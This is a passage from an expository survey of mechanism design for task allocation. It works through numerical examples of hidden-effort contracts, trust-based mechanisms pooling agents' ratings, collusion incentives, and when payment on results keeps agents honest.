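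Suppose each carrier's share is 10%. If the relay delivers the parcel, welfare is 20 − 2 = 18, so each carrier receives a bonus of 1.8 on top of its costs. Each pays 0.2 if carrier 2 loses the parcel and 0.1 if carrier 1 loses it. Each carrier's expected profit is 0.35, so the centre keeps 2.8 of the expected welfare of 3.5. The centre can keep as close to the full 3.5 as it likes by making the shares smaller.

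Honesty is again only an ex-post equilibrium. If carrier 1's first leg always fails, carrier 2 loses 0.1 on the relay and would gain 0.1 on average from the direct route, so it still has a reason to correct a false claim. Small shares also weaken the incentive to be honest. If carrier 2 misleads the centre into using the direct route when the relay is better, it loses 0.25 on average with a 10% share but only 0.025 with a 1% share. A minor private reason to avoid the job could outweigh the smaller loss. The centre must also know the true costs, because a carrier that could inflate its expenses would gain far more from that than from its bonus.

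Conitzer and Vidali's scheduling rule avoids fines without checking anyone's costs. A simpler version charges each machine for the time the others actually spent and credits it with the time they would have been expected to need without that machine. If the others take unusually long, the charge exceeds the credit and the machine pays a fine. Conitzer and Vidali's rule instead gives a machine that doesn't finish the job a credit equal to the others' actual time, which cancels the charge.

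A machine could influence this credit by finding a solution and hiding it. The credit would then reflect the time the others actually went on to need instead of the time they were expected to need. The two are equal on average, so the machine gains nothing by hiding the solution. This way of calculating credit works because the other machines would have done the same work in the same order without that machine. In the delivery example, removing carrier 2 changes the route, so carrier 1's journey on the relay doesn't show what would have happened without carrier 2.

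### When success depends on hidden effort

The carriers have fixed probabilities of success, and the difficulty is getting them to report these honestly. In many teams, a worker's reliability also depends on how hard it tries. In *Combinatorial agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2012) study a centre that can see only whether the whole project succeeded, not who tried. It can pay workers for success but cannot fine them. Three of the four researchers first presented the model in 2006.

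In one example, a project succeeds only if both of its parts succeed, and each part has its own worker. A part succeeds with probability 3/4 if its worker tries and 1/4 if the worker does not. Trying costs the worker 1. The project therefore succeeds with probability 9/16 if both workers try, 3/16 if one does and 1/16 if neither does.

The smallest payment on success that persuades a worker to try is the cost of its effort divided by the amount that effort adds to the project's chance of success (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026, *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*). That amount depends on whether the worker's colleague is also trying. If the colleague is trying, the worker's effort adds 3/8, so a worker whose effort costs 1 needs a payment of 8/3, or about 2.67. If the colleague is not trying, the same effort adds only 1/8, and the worker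 needs 8.

Motivating one worker is therefore a poor choice, because it costs more per success than motivating both and succeeds a third as often. The centre does best to motivate nobody if the project is worth less than 6 and both workers if it is worth more. If the centre could see how hard each worker tried, it could repay each one's cost of 1 and would hire both whenever the project was worth more than 4. Babaioff and colleagues prove that this all-or-nothing pattern holds for any number of identical workers when the project needs every part to succeed.

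If instead either part is enough for the project to succeed, a worker whose colleague is already trying adds only 1/8 to the chance of success. To get both to try, the centre would have to pay each 8, compared with 2.67 for one worker alone. It hires one worker when the project is worth more than about 5.8, but doesn't hire the second until the project is worth about 103. If it could see effort, it would hire the second once the project was worth 8.

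### Trust among the workers

When both parts have to succeed, payments of 2.67 work only if each worker expects the other to try. If a worker expects its colleague not to try, trying would raise its expected payment by only a third of a unit, at a cost of 1, so it would not try either. The same contract therefore has a second equilibrium in which neither worker tries. Babaioff and colleagues assume that the centre can steer the workers towards the better equilibrium.

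A centre that can't rely on this could pay one worker slightly more than 8, enough to make it try whatever its colleague does. The other could then count on that effort and would need only slightly more than 2.67. The workers' distrust therefore doubles the total payment on success from 5.33 to 10.67, and the project has to be worth 12 instead of 6 before the centre hires both workers.

Letting workers see one another's progress can reduce these costs. Babaioff and colleagues cite a model in which workers act in turn and learn something about the others' effort before choosing their own. This information reduces the total payment when the workers are complements (for example, when both parts have to succeed) but not when they are substitutes (for example, when either part is enough).

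If the second worker starts only after the first part has succeeded, its effort raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4, so a payment of 2 is enough. The first worker still needs 2.67, which makes the total 4.67 instead of 5.33. The second worker no longer has to trust the first, because it can see that the first part is done.

When the second worker waits for the first, it is also no longer always best for the centre to motivate both workers or neither. If the project is worth between 3 and 6, the centre does best to motivate only the second worker, who then works only if the first part happens to succeed without effort. If the project is worth more than 6, the centre does best to motivate both. The workers then receive different payments for the same effort, which some organisations would not accept. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026) study contracts that pay every hired worker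 the same amount in *Equal-Pay Contracts*.

### What the centre gains by watching

Babaioff and colleagues find that monitoring effort is most valuable when workers are complements. In the example where both parts have to succeed, a project worth 6 gives the centre an expected profit of 11/8 if it can see effort but only 3/8 if it can't. In other projects with complementary workers, hidden effort can cost the centre almost all of its profit. With substitutes, the ratio between the two profits grows at most in proportion to team size. Occasional checks can also be enough. If the centre can check a worker's effort only one time in four, it can pay four times the worker's cost of effort whenever a check finds the worker trying.

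The centre may gain nothing from checking each worker's results, which is different from checking its effort. In *Hidden-Action in Network Routing*, Feldman, Chuang and colleagues (2007) study messages that pass through several routers, whose owners may give them low priority or drop them. They found that, depending on the network's layout, monitoring each hop may not benefit the sender or the system as a whole.

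In the project where the second worker waits for the first, finding out which part failed doesn't save the centre any money, because it still can't tell bad luck from lack of effort. If the centre can see that the first part succeeded, it can pay the first worker 2 for that alone. The first part succeeds three times in four, so this costs 1.5 on average. If the centre sees only the final result, it has to pay the first worker 2.67, but only when the whole project succeeds. That happens nine times in sixteen, so the average cost is also 1.5.

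### Whether to tell workers the odds

A centre may know more than its workers about a project's chances, for example because it has seen a competitor's technology. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the centre's profit when it tells workers everything with its profit under the most profitable combination of disclosure and pay. Full disclosure always preserves at least three quarters of that profit when workers are substitutes, but can eliminate it when they are complements.

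The example of the second case has two workers, whose efforts cost 2 and 4, and two equally likely situations. In the first situation, the project yields 8 on average if both workers try and 2 if only one does. Each worker's effort adds 6 if the other also tries, so they need 2/6 and 4/6 of the proceeds, which leaves the centre nothing. In the second situation, the yields are different and the workers need 3/10 and 7/10, which again leaves the centre nothing. Hiring only one worker doesn't help in either situation.

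If the centre keeps the situation secret, the workers respond to the average effect of their effort. They then need shares of 6/19 and 28/41, which add up to slightly less than one. Secrecy helps because the share a worker needs is its cost divided by what its effort adds. If workers know the situation, the share they need rises more when their effort adds little than it falls when their effort adds a lot, so the average share is higher. With secrecy, the centre can pay according to the average contribution instead.

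The example proves that full disclosure can eliminate all of the centre's profit, but not that the loss can be large, because the profit here is only about 0.009 from a project that yields 7.3 on average. When workers are substitutes, the centre can respond to bad news about a worker's contribution by dropping that worker, without making the others more expensive to motivate. If they are complements, dropping one makes the others' effort less valuable, so motivating them costs more.

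### Choosing the team

Complementarity also makes it harder to work out whom to hire. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani review algorithms that choose a team when the centre can look up any group's chance of success. When workers are substitutes for one another, an efficient algorithm from 2023 guaranteed only about 1/643 of the best possible profit. Their method, published in September 2026, guarantees about 1/6. Two months later, Dütting and colleagues raised the guarantee to about 1/2.3.

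No comparable guarantee exists once workers can be complements. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani prove that, for a class of projects that allows only certain kinds of complementarity, any efficient algorithm can guarantee only a fraction of the best profit, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of workers grows. This is a worst-case result, and some projects with complements are easy. If the workers are identical and every part has to succeed, the centre only has to compare hiring everyone with hiring no one.

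These models of hidden effort assume that the centre knows each worker's cost and how effort affects the chance of success. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, drop this assumption, so workers can both misreport their abilities and avoid effort. They show that, for a single task, a worker's incentives depend only on its cost divided by its probability of success, which is the smallest payment on success that makes the job worth attempting. In the earlier film example, this ratio is 200 for workers 1 and 3 and about 167 for worker 2.

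The most profitable mechanism for a single task is then fairly simple. It never fines anyone, and it can make honesty a dominant strategy without reducing the centre's profit. But it maximises that profit instead of total welfare, so it may leave a worthwhile task undone. With several tasks, there may be no most profitable mechanism, because the centre can sometimes keep raising its profit by making certain assignments rarer and paying more for them. Even with several tasks, Bollini and colleagues assume that each has a single worker and its own value. In a relay, the payment that makes a job worth attempting can also depend on the reliability of the workers who come later.

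## Choosing a worker on the pooled opinions of its peers

Payment on results can stop a contractor such as PoorRender from lying, but not from honestly overrating its own work. Other agents may judge that work better. In *Trust-Based Mechanism Design*, Dash, Ramchurn and Jennings (2004) proposed having every agent report how well the others have performed and having the centre pool these reports when it assigns a task. Ramchurn and colleagues published a revised mechanism in 2009. A worker's competitors are often the agents who know it best, so both mechanisms have to keep agents honest about one another as well as about themselves.

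In both mechanisms, each agent rates each worker with its own estimate of that worker's probability of success. The centre combines the ratings into a single trust score for each worker, most simply by taking a weighted average.

### Why ask other agents?

One reason to pool opinions is that a single agent sees only a few of a worker's results. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of a requester that has hired a worker for ten tasks and could learn from another requester that has hired the same worker for fifty. If the worker's true success rate is 80%, the rate observed over ten tasks will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. Over all sixty tasks, the typical error falls to about 5 points.

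Agents also have different standards, so some opinions are more useful to a requester than others. *Multi-Agent Negotiation Using Trust and Persuasion* (Ramchurn, 2005) gives the example of a Ferrari owner choosing a garage to repair an engine. The owner would give more weight to another Ferrari owner's opinion than to a Robin Reliant driver's, whose car is a cheap three-wheeler. The weights in the average can reflect such differences, although the requester may first have to learn them from experience.

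A third reason is that workers may overrate themselves. Dash (2006), in *Distributed Mechanisms for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 500 rounds of task allocation among six agents. The workers gave biased reports about themselves, and the agents also learned from the results they observed. The table shows the expected value of the chosen assignments once the results had settled, where 1 is the best possible.

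| Basis for judging reliability | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Other agents' experience only | 1 |
| Worker's own report has a 25% weight | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Worker's own report has a 50% weight | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Worker's own report only | 0.80 |
| Reliability ignored | 0.91 |

Agents relying on observed results took 116 rounds to reach the best assignment. Giving the workers' biased reports about themselves a 50% weight was worse than ignoring reliability. The simulated agents passed on what they had observed about others, so the experiment measures the harm done by biased self-reports but does not test whether competitors would be honest about one another.

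### How the first version left room for lies

Dash illustrates the temptation to lie with an example in which a task is worth 210 to a requester. Three workers could do it, and the requester's trust in each is a weighted average of ratings from the requester and all three workers.

| Worker | Cost | Pooled trust | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.5 | 65 |
| 2 | 80 | 1 | 130 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.87 | 132.7 |

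Worker 3 should get the job, but only by a small margin. Worker 2's ratings have a weight of 0.2 in the average, and its honest rating of worker 3 is 0.8. If worker 2 reports a rating for worker 3 below about 0.736, worker 2 gets the job instead.

Dash's payment rule, which closely resembles the 2004 rule, tries to remove this temptation by cancelling the effect of the ratings an agent gives on its own payment. A worker that wins only because of the ratings it gave is paid the cost it reported. If worker 2 reports its true cost of 80, it therefore gains nothing by underrating worker 3.

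But worker 2 can gain by telling two lies at once. If it rates worker 3 at 0, pooled trust in worker 3 falls to 0.71 and worker 3's net value falls to 99.1. Worker 2 can then claim a cost of 110 and still win, because its reported net value of 100 is higher. It receives 110 for work that costs it 80, whether or not it succeeds.

Dash argues that workers would not overstate their costs because doing so makes them less likely to win. Worker 2, for example, would lose the job if it claimed a cost of 111. But this risk only limits how far it can exaggerate, and a worker with a good idea of what the others will report could still profit from overstating its cost. Ramchurn and colleagues later called the strategy "risky, but potentially profitable" and attributed it to payments that did not depend on whether the task succeeded.

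### A false report about a rival

Making payments depend on results is not enough by itself. Ramchurn and colleagues show this with an example in which either of two agents could do a task worth 1 at no cost. The centre gives the two agents' ratings equal weight.

| | Rating of agent 1 | Rating of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From agent 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| From agent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Pooled trust | 0.7 | 0.8 |

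Agent 2 should do the task. A simple extension of Porter and colleagues' rule would pay the winner 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus the best net value available without the winner. The centre would calculate that value without using the winner's own ratings, so the winner could not reduce it by lying.

If agent 1 is honest, it loses the job and gets nothing. If it rates agent 2 at 0, pooled trust in agent 2 falls to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. The centre then subtracts 0.6, the value agent 2 would provide according to agent 2's own rating alone. Agent 1 receives 0.4 if it succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails, so with a 0.7 chance of success it gains 0.1 on average. Agent 2 loses the 0.2 it would have made as the honest winner, and the expected value of the task falls from 0.8 to 0.7. A rating as high as 0.79 would have the same effect and be much harder to recognise as a lie.

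When workers report only on themselves, a worker that displaces a better rival loses money because the amount subtracted is the rival's full net value. Here, much of the evidence that agent 2 is the better worker comes from agent 1. Ignoring that evidence reduces the amount subtracted from 0.8 to 0.6, which makes it profitable for agent 1 to take the job. Including agent 1's ratings would be worse, because its rating of 0 would reduce the amount subtracted to 0.3 and raise agent 1's expected gain to 0.4.

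### Paying the losers on the winner's result

The 2009 mechanism solves this problem by giving every agent a stake in the winner's success. If V is the value of the task, the payments are:

- winner: (V if it succeeds, 0 if it fails) − B
- each loser: (V if the winner succeeds, 0 if it fails) − the winner's reported cost − B

B can differ between agents and depend on the other agents' reports, but an agent's own report must never affect its own B.

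If B is 0.6 for both agents in the example, each receives 0.4 if the task succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails, whoever does the work. When agent 1 is honest, agent 2 does the task and agent 1 expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If agent 1 lies and wins the task, it expects to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Lying therefore leaves it 0.1 worse off, whereas before it gained 0.1 by lying.

The losers' payment includes the winner's cost so that everybody wants the task to go to the worker with the highest net value, not just the most reliable one. Suppose the film company from the earlier example uses this mechanism, pooled trust in worker 2 is 0.9, and B is 100 for everyone.

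| | Worker 2 | Each loser |
|---|---|---|
| Payment on success | 200 | 50 |
| Payment on failure | −100 | −250 |
| Own cost | 150 | 0 |
| Profit on success | 50 | 50 |
| Profit on failure | −250 | −250 |
| Expected profit | 20 | 20 |

In general, if the winner has cost c and the pooled trust in it is t, every agent expects to gain

tV − c − B

The first two terms are the expected welfare from the assignment, and an agent's report cannot change its own B. As in ordinary VCG, an agent therefore does best by reporting both its costs and its ratings honestly, because it gains most when the centre finds the best assignment.

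### Why payments have to wait for the result

Agent 1's opinion of agent 2 affects what the task is worth to the requester, so values are interdependent. As Ramchurn and colleagues recount, the economists Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showed in 2001 that mechanisms with a single round of reports cannot be efficient in such cases. Dash adds that this happens when each agent's private information has several parts, such as its own cost and its opinions of several others.

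The two-agent example helps explain why. Suppose the centre fixes all payments as soon as it has the reports. Agent 1's gain from winning or losing then depends on the payment and its own cost, but not on how good agent 2 really is. Agent 1 therefore wants the same assignment whether it thinks highly or poorly of agent 2, even though the efficient allocation may differ. As a result, the centre cannot give agent 1 a positive reason to reveal its opinion in both cases.

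In 2004 Claudio Mezzetti, who later worked on the 2009 mechanism, got around this by having agents report twice. They first report what they know, and the centre decides. After experiencing the outcome, they report how much it was worth to them, and the payments depend on these second reports.

Ramchurn and colleagues need only one round of reports because the centre can see whether the task succeeded, which replaces the second report. When agent 1's payment depends on agent 2's success, agent 1's opinion of agent 2 affects which assignment it prefers. A single round also works only if agents have no other interest in who gets the task. For example, a data centre that would win more business if its rival lost a contract might still gain by giving that rival a low rating.

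### When agents doubt the pooled estimate

The argument for honesty as the best strategy rests on the assumption that pooled trust equals the winner's true probability of success. In particular, Ramchurn and colleagues assume that agents take one another's ratings at face value. They consider this natural when the agents' past dealings are public, as on eBay.

In the example, agent 2 rates agent 1 at 0.8 and itself at 0.6, but the pooled figures are 0.7 and 0.8 because agent 1 rates agent 2 above itself. If agent 2 trusts only its own experience, it believes the centre is about to choose the wrong worker. With B at 0.6, it expects to gain nothing if it does the task itself and 0.2 if agent 1 does it. Agent 2 can get agent 1 chosen by lowering its rating of itself from 0.6 to 0.3, which reduces pooled trust in agent 2 to 0.65, below agent 1's 0.7.

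This lie improves the assignment if agent 2 is right, but reduces the expected value of the task from 0.8 to 0.7 if the pooled figures are right. Carrier 2 faced a similar choice in the delivery example, when it suspected carrier 1 of overstating its reliability. Giving all agents a stake in success makes them want the best worker to get the job, but an agent that thinks the others' ratings are mistaken may then distort its own to correct the pool.

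Ramchurn and colleagues say that honesty is a dominant strategy in the mechanism only on the assumption that agents treat the others' ratings as true. Without that assumption, honesty is an ex-post equilibrium. In a 2008 draft, they claimed only that honesty was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by lying as long as the others were honest.

The choice of pooling rule also matters, because only some rules preserve honesty. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings work out which ones do in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*. Ramchurn and colleagues had earlier said that any rule would do.

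Even if all the agents are honest, their pooled estimate may be too high. If pooled trust in agent 2 is 0.8 but it succeeds only half the time, each agent expects to gain 0.2 and instead loses 0.1 on average. The centre keeps 0.7 on average, compared with 0.4 if the estimate had been right. It therefore makes more money when the agents are overconfident, although repeated losses would give them a reason to leave.

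### How much the centre can subtract

If B is zero, no honest agent expects to lose by taking part, since the centre does not assign a task with a negative net value. But the centre then pays each of the two agents the full value of the task whenever the task succeeds. In the example, it pays out 1.6 on average for a task with an expected value of 0.8. Raising B saves the centre money, but agents will not take part if B is too high.

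In ordinary VCG, the centre subtracts what the others could achieve without the agent. Under the 2009 mechanism, removing an agent also removes its ratings, which can change the value of every remaining assignment. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore use a worst-case rule. The centre replaces the agent's actual ratings with whichever possible ones would most reduce the welfare available to the others. It then finds the best assignment that does not involve the agent and sets B to the welfare from that assignment.

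To find B for agent 1, the centre considers giving the task to agent 2. It combines agent 2's rating of itself, 0.6, with the lowest rating that agent 1 could have given. B happens to be the same for agent 2. The result depends on the lowest rating the centre thinks is possible.

| Lowest possible rating | B | Each agent's expected gain | Centre's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
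| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The centre breaks even when the lowest possible rating is 0.2. The rule therefore works best when even poor workers are fairly reliable. If they might be useless, the centre has to pay a lot for honest opinions, even when every agent it deals with is competent.

Ramchurn and colleagues also consider a fixed B when the possible ratings are 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The centre would have to set B at 0.3 to keep even the lowest-rated agents willing to join, and it could then pay out 1 on average for a task with an expected value of only 0.8. It could instead keep B at 0.6, but agents with very low ratings would stay away. This saves money, but the centre loses those agents' labour and their opinions of others.

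They suggest that full participation may be worth the expense for a government that wants to support its construction industry, or for a company that hopes one successful film will bring many more contracts.

The worst-case rule also lets agents profit by colluding. Suppose ratings can go as low as 0, and both agents agree to rate themselves at 0 while reporting honestly about each other. Pooled trust falls to 0.4 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2, so agent 2 still gets the task and succeeds with probability 0.8. But B falls from 0.3 to 0 for both agents because each agent's B depends on the other's self-rating. Each agent's expected gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the centre's expected loss rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

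Neither agent loses anything by keeping this agreement, because an agent's rating of itself affects only the other's payment unless that rating changes who gets the task. The proof that honesty is best covers only cases where a single agent changes its report, so it does not rule out such agreements.

Repeating the mechanism gives agents more opportunities to cheat. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that agents might accept losses in early rounds to damage competitors with false reports or corner the market with low prices. They suggest letting agents learn about one another before the mechanism begins, then running it only once.

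### Losers who pay for someone else's failure

In the film example, if worker 2 fails, each of the other data centres owes 250 even though it did no work. The losers share the winner's risk but have no control over how well the winner does the job. The earlier problems with workers who dislike risk or cannot pay fines now apply to everyone whose opinion the centre wants.

The payments also give the film company a reason to prefer that worker 2 fail. If worker 2 succeeds, the company receives images worth 300 but pays out 200 + 50 + 50 = 300, so it gains nothing. If worker 2 fails, the company collects 100 + 250 + 250 = 600 in fines. Its average profit of 60 comes entirely from failures.

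If the company also decides whether the images are acceptable, it can gain 900 by reporting a success as a failure and keeping the images. It could gain only 300 this way when the centre paid only the winner, because each additional agent adds the full value of the task to the difference between the two outcomes.

Ramchurn and colleagues reply that a requester has a strong reason to admit that a worker succeeded, because it will want the worker to be available next time and a large fine could bankrupt the worker. This may be true of a requester with regular work and few workers to choose from, but it is less convincing for a one-off job or when keeping a worker is worth little compared with the fines.

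### Many requesters and many tasks

The mechanism can also handle several requesters and tasks at once. The centre then acts as a clearing house. Each agent reports what it would pay for various sets of tasks, what it would charge to perform others, and how it rates each worker on each requester's tasks. The centre chooses the assignment with the highest expected total value minus total cost, and later pays each agent:

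(value of the tasks actually completed for the other agents) − (the others' reported costs) − B

The agent also receives the value of any tasks completed for it and bears its own costs. Adding these to the payment gives total welfare minus B, so the reasoning for a single task still applies.

A requester can value a set of tasks at more than the sum of their separate values. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of an agent that values three tasks at 100 if all succeed and at 10 if only the first two do. Suppose any other combination is worthless and each task has an independent 0.9 chance of success. The set is then worth 0.729 × 100 + 0.081 × 10 = 73.7 on average. All three workers bear their costs whatever the outcome, so the model does not cover tasks whose workers wait to see whether an earlier one succeeds.

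A requester that is separate from the centre has less to gain by denying that a task succeeded. Its payment depends on the tasks completed for others, so a false verdict brings it no money, though the payment rule does not reward an accurate one either.

Ramchurn and colleagues argue that the centre always profits in an example where every agent wants one task done, each task is worth 1 if it succeeds, and the work costs nothing. Suppose there are ten agents, all ratings are 0.8, and the lowest possible rating is 0.6. The tasks' total value is then 8 on average, and the centre pays each agent 0.18, or 1.8 in total. If ratings could go as low as 0, the centre would pay 7.2 in total.

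The centre profits only if it owns the value of the completed tasks, as a parent company might when its business units are the requesters. An independent marketplace operator would not receive the 8, so it would lose the 1.8 or 7.2. Ramchurn and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism does not balance its budget, and that balancing it would mean giving up either efficiency or the guarantee that every agent is willing to join.

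### The cost of computing an assignment

In an ordinary exchange, a requester does not care who performs a task, so each request has one value. When trust matters, the expected value of a request depends on which workers carry it out. If 15 workers can each do any of five tasks, there are 15⁵ = 759,375 ways to assign workers to one request for all five. Twenty such requests give about 15 million possible assignments, and adding a sixth task to each request would multiply that number by 15.

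Ramchurn and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. No fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonably good approximation in every case, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

They tested a commercial optimisation program on randomly generated problems with 20 requesters and 15 workers. Most agents bid on only some of the tasks, so these problems had far fewer possibilities than the example above.

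| Number of tasks | Worst-case running time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 3 days |

The number of tasks affected the running time much more than the number of agents. Most problems took far less time than the worst cases. The tests used a 3 GHz computer with 2 GB of memory, and modern equipment would be faster. But because the time grows exponentially with the number of tasks, a faster computer can handle only a few more of them.

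These times also cover only the assignment. The centre still has to solve another optimisation problem for each agent to find that agent's B. With 35 agents and ten tasks, the payments alone would take more than three months if each problem took three days to solve.

The centre can estimate the number of possible assignments in advance and limit how many tasks or bids each agent submits. It could also give up on finding the best overall assignment. *Continuous Double Auctions with Execution Uncertainty*, by van Valkenhoef, Ramchurn and colleagues, adds trust to a market in which buyers and sellers post offers at any time and trade whenever two offers match.

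## When paying for results stops producing honest reports

Paying for results can keep agents honest about a single task, a relay and one another's reliability, though sometimes only if the others are honest too. Zhao and colleagues asked how much further the method extends. Their model allows almost any preferences, so an agent may care who it works with or lose out from work it takes no part in. They concluded that honesty is guaranteed only if every agent is neutral about the risk of failure.

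### A parcel that never arrives

In the example, two carriers can deliver a parcel that is worth 1 to carrier 2 if it arrives. Carrier 2 can carry it the whole way, succeeding half the time. Alternatively, carrier 1 can carry it on the first leg and hand it to carrier 2 for the second. Carrier 1 always fails on the first leg, though carrier 2 never fails on the second. Neither carrier has any costs, so the direct route has an expected value of 0.5 and the relay is worth nothing.

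Suppose the centre pays carrier 1 the value that carrier 2 can expect, calculated from the reports alone. If carrier 1 is honest, the centre chooses the direct route and carrier 1 receives 0.5. If carrier 1 claims a success rate of 0.9, the centre chooses the relay and pays it 0.9, even though it loses the parcel. Any claim above 0.5 makes the centre switch to the relay.

Paying for results removes the temptation to lie. As in the earlier delivery example, each worker receives the value the others actually get minus the most they could expect without that worker. Without carrier 1, carrier 2 would still expect 0.5 from the direct route, so an honest carrier 1 receives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. If carrier 1 lies, the parcel never arrives and carrier 1 pays a fine of 0.5.

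### Values that follow a straight line

Zhao and colleagues prove that this rule makes honesty an ex-post equilibrium if every agent's value for every assignment is multilinear. This means that the value is a straight-line function of each worker's probability of success when the other probabilities stay fixed. For a worker with probability p:

value at p = p × (value if the worker is certain to succeed) + (1 − p) × (value if it is certain to fail)

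The right-hand side is the average of the values after success and after failure. An agent whose values satisfy the equation is therefore risk neutral.

The relay satisfies the condition because its value is the product of the two carriers' probabilities. Raising carrier 1's probability by 0.1 adds 0.1 times carrier 2's probability, whatever carrier 1's probability was before. If both carriers have the same probability p, the relay is worth p², which curves only because both probabilities change at once.

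A requester who values a *single* worker of reliability p at p² breaks the condition, since a 50% chance of success is then worth only a quarter as much as certainty. Zhao and colleagues give the example of booking a taxi to catch a flight, when people don't want to risk an unreliable driver. They also mention the opposite attitude, as when people willingly attempt open research questions they will probably fail to answer.

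### Why honesty depends on the straight line

To see why the condition is sufficient, consider a worker that succeeds with probability p. Its expected payment includes p times the others' value if it succeeds plus (1 − p) times their value if it fails. If the values are linear in p, this sum equals the others' expected value. Adding the worker's own value gives the whole group's welfare minus a fixed amount, so honesty is best for the same reason as in VCG, provided the others are also honest.

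If one agent's value is a nonlinear function of the worker's reliability, the average of its values after success and failure differs from the value it places on the worker's actual reliability. The worker's expected profit includes this gap, so the worker prefers the assignment with the highest sum of welfare and gap. Zhao and colleagues take two assignments with different gaps and adjust the worker's own values until one assignment has slightly more welfare but the other has the larger sum. An honest report leads to the first assignment, so the worker gains by lying to get the second.

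This proves that every curved value gives an agent a reason to lie in some group, but not in every group. Zhao and colleagues change the parcel example so that carrier 2 values the relay at the square of carrier 1's probability times its own. Nobody gains by lying, because carrier 1 is certain to fail, and the curve and the straight line meet at zero. But if carrier 1 succeeded with probability 0.7, the relay would be worth 0.49, slightly less than the direct route's 0.5. Carrier 1 could get the relay chosen by claiming 0.8, and would make 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on average.

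Honest reporting is much harder to achieve if the centre can't check results. Zhao and colleagues apply a theorem by Jehiel and Moldovanu to independent tasks whose values everybody knows. Suppose a worker gains twice as much from completing one job as from another, and the other workers' reliability determines which job it gets. A mechanism can then be efficient and elicit honest reports only if the first job is also worth exactly twice as much to the whole group. Paying for results removes this requirement.

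### A requester who dislikes risk

Suppose a requester values a worker with success probability p at p² and has a safe alternative worth 0.6. A worker with no costs should get the job only if p² is above 0.6, or p is above about 0.775. Under payment on results, the worker receives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if it succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails, so its expected profit is p − 0.6.

| Worker's probability | Value to the requester | Should it get the job? | Its expected profit if hired |
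|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | No | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | No | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | Yes | 0.2 |

The worker with probability 0.7 can therefore gain by claiming 0.8, and the group then loses 0.11, the difference between 0.6 and 0.49. If the requester instead likes risk and values reliability at the square root of p, a worker with probability 0.5 would be worth about 0.71 and should get the job. But that worker would lose 0.1 on average if hired, so it would understate its reliability to avoid the job.

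The problem arises only if money can't make up for a failed task. Under payment on results, a requester that cared only about money would end up with 0.6 whether or not the task succeeded, so it would have no reason to value a 0.7 chance of success at less than 0.7. Zhao and colleagues' model instead adds payments to a value that already reflects the requester's dislike of risk, which suits a traveller for whom money can't make up for a missed flight.

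Their theorem also applies only to this particular payment rule. If the centre knows that the requester values reliability at p², a different rule can restore honesty. Suppose the worker claims a probability r and wins the job if r² is above 0.6. It then receives 2r − r² − 0.6 if it succeeds and −r² − 0.6 if it fails. Its expected profit is

2pr − r² − 0.6 = p² − 0.6 − (r − p)²

The last term is a penalty for inaccuracy. An honest worker expects to earn exactly what it adds to the requester's value, and any false claim that wins the job earns it less. The worker with probability 0.7 can no longer profit by winning. The payment is a version of the quadratic scoring rule, a standard way to reward accurate forecasts. It still works if workers have private costs, provided the centre subtracts the reported cost from r² when it decides whether to hire. The drawback is a larger fine after a failure,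 which rises from 0.6 to 1.24 for an honest worker with probability 0.8.

No such rule exists for the requester who likes risk if the worker's cost is also private. Under any one contract, a worker's average payment is linear in p. If workers can choose among contracts, the average payment from the best one can rise faster as p increases, but never more slowly. To hire workers exactly when they are worth their cost, the payment has to follow the requester's value, which is the square root of p and rises more slowly as p increases.

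### Do pooled opinions have to follow a straight line too?

In their extension to pooled opinions, Zhao and colleagues claim that honesty also requires a multilinear pooling rule, meaning that the pooled estimate is a straight-line function of each agent's opinion when the other opinions stay fixed. A weighted average and the product of all the opinions both meet this condition, but taking the highest opinion does not. If one agent rates a worker at 0.6, a second agent's rating has no effect until it passes 0.6, after which it alone determines the estimate.

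In the 2016 version, Zhao and colleagues present this as a generalisation, saying that the earlier trust-based mechanism relies on "linear trust aggregation" and that their own result covers "a much wider class". But Ramchurn and colleagues used the weighted average only as an example, and wrote that their mechanism placed "no restriction" on the form of the pooling rule. The later claim is therefore narrower than the earlier one, and the two conflict over rules such as taking the highest opinion.

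The payment rules help show which claim is right. Ramchurn and colleagues' rule pays every agent, including those that did no work, according to which tasks actually succeed. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives a worker one amount if its own task succeeds and another if it fails. Both amounts also depend on how the other workers actually perform, according to the paper, and not on what they reported. For a single task, both rules therefore give each agent the value of the task if it succeeds, minus any cost to the others and an amount that the agent's own report cannot change.

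In the earlier example of two agents who rate themselves and each other, agent 1's highest rating is 0.8, given by agent 2, and agent 2's highest is 1, given by agent 1. If the centre uses each agent's highest rating, agent 2 gets the job. Agent 1 could win it by rating agent 2 below 0.8, but its expected payment would then fall by 0.2. This holds under both payment rules, so the incentive to report honestly remains under a pooling rule that Zhao and colleagues exclude.

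This result holds whatever the numbers are. Both papers assume that the pooled estimate is the worker's true probability of success, so an agent whose payment depends on the actual outcome expects the value of the task times that estimate, however the centre calculated it. The pooling therefore doesn't have to be multilinear, although the values still do.

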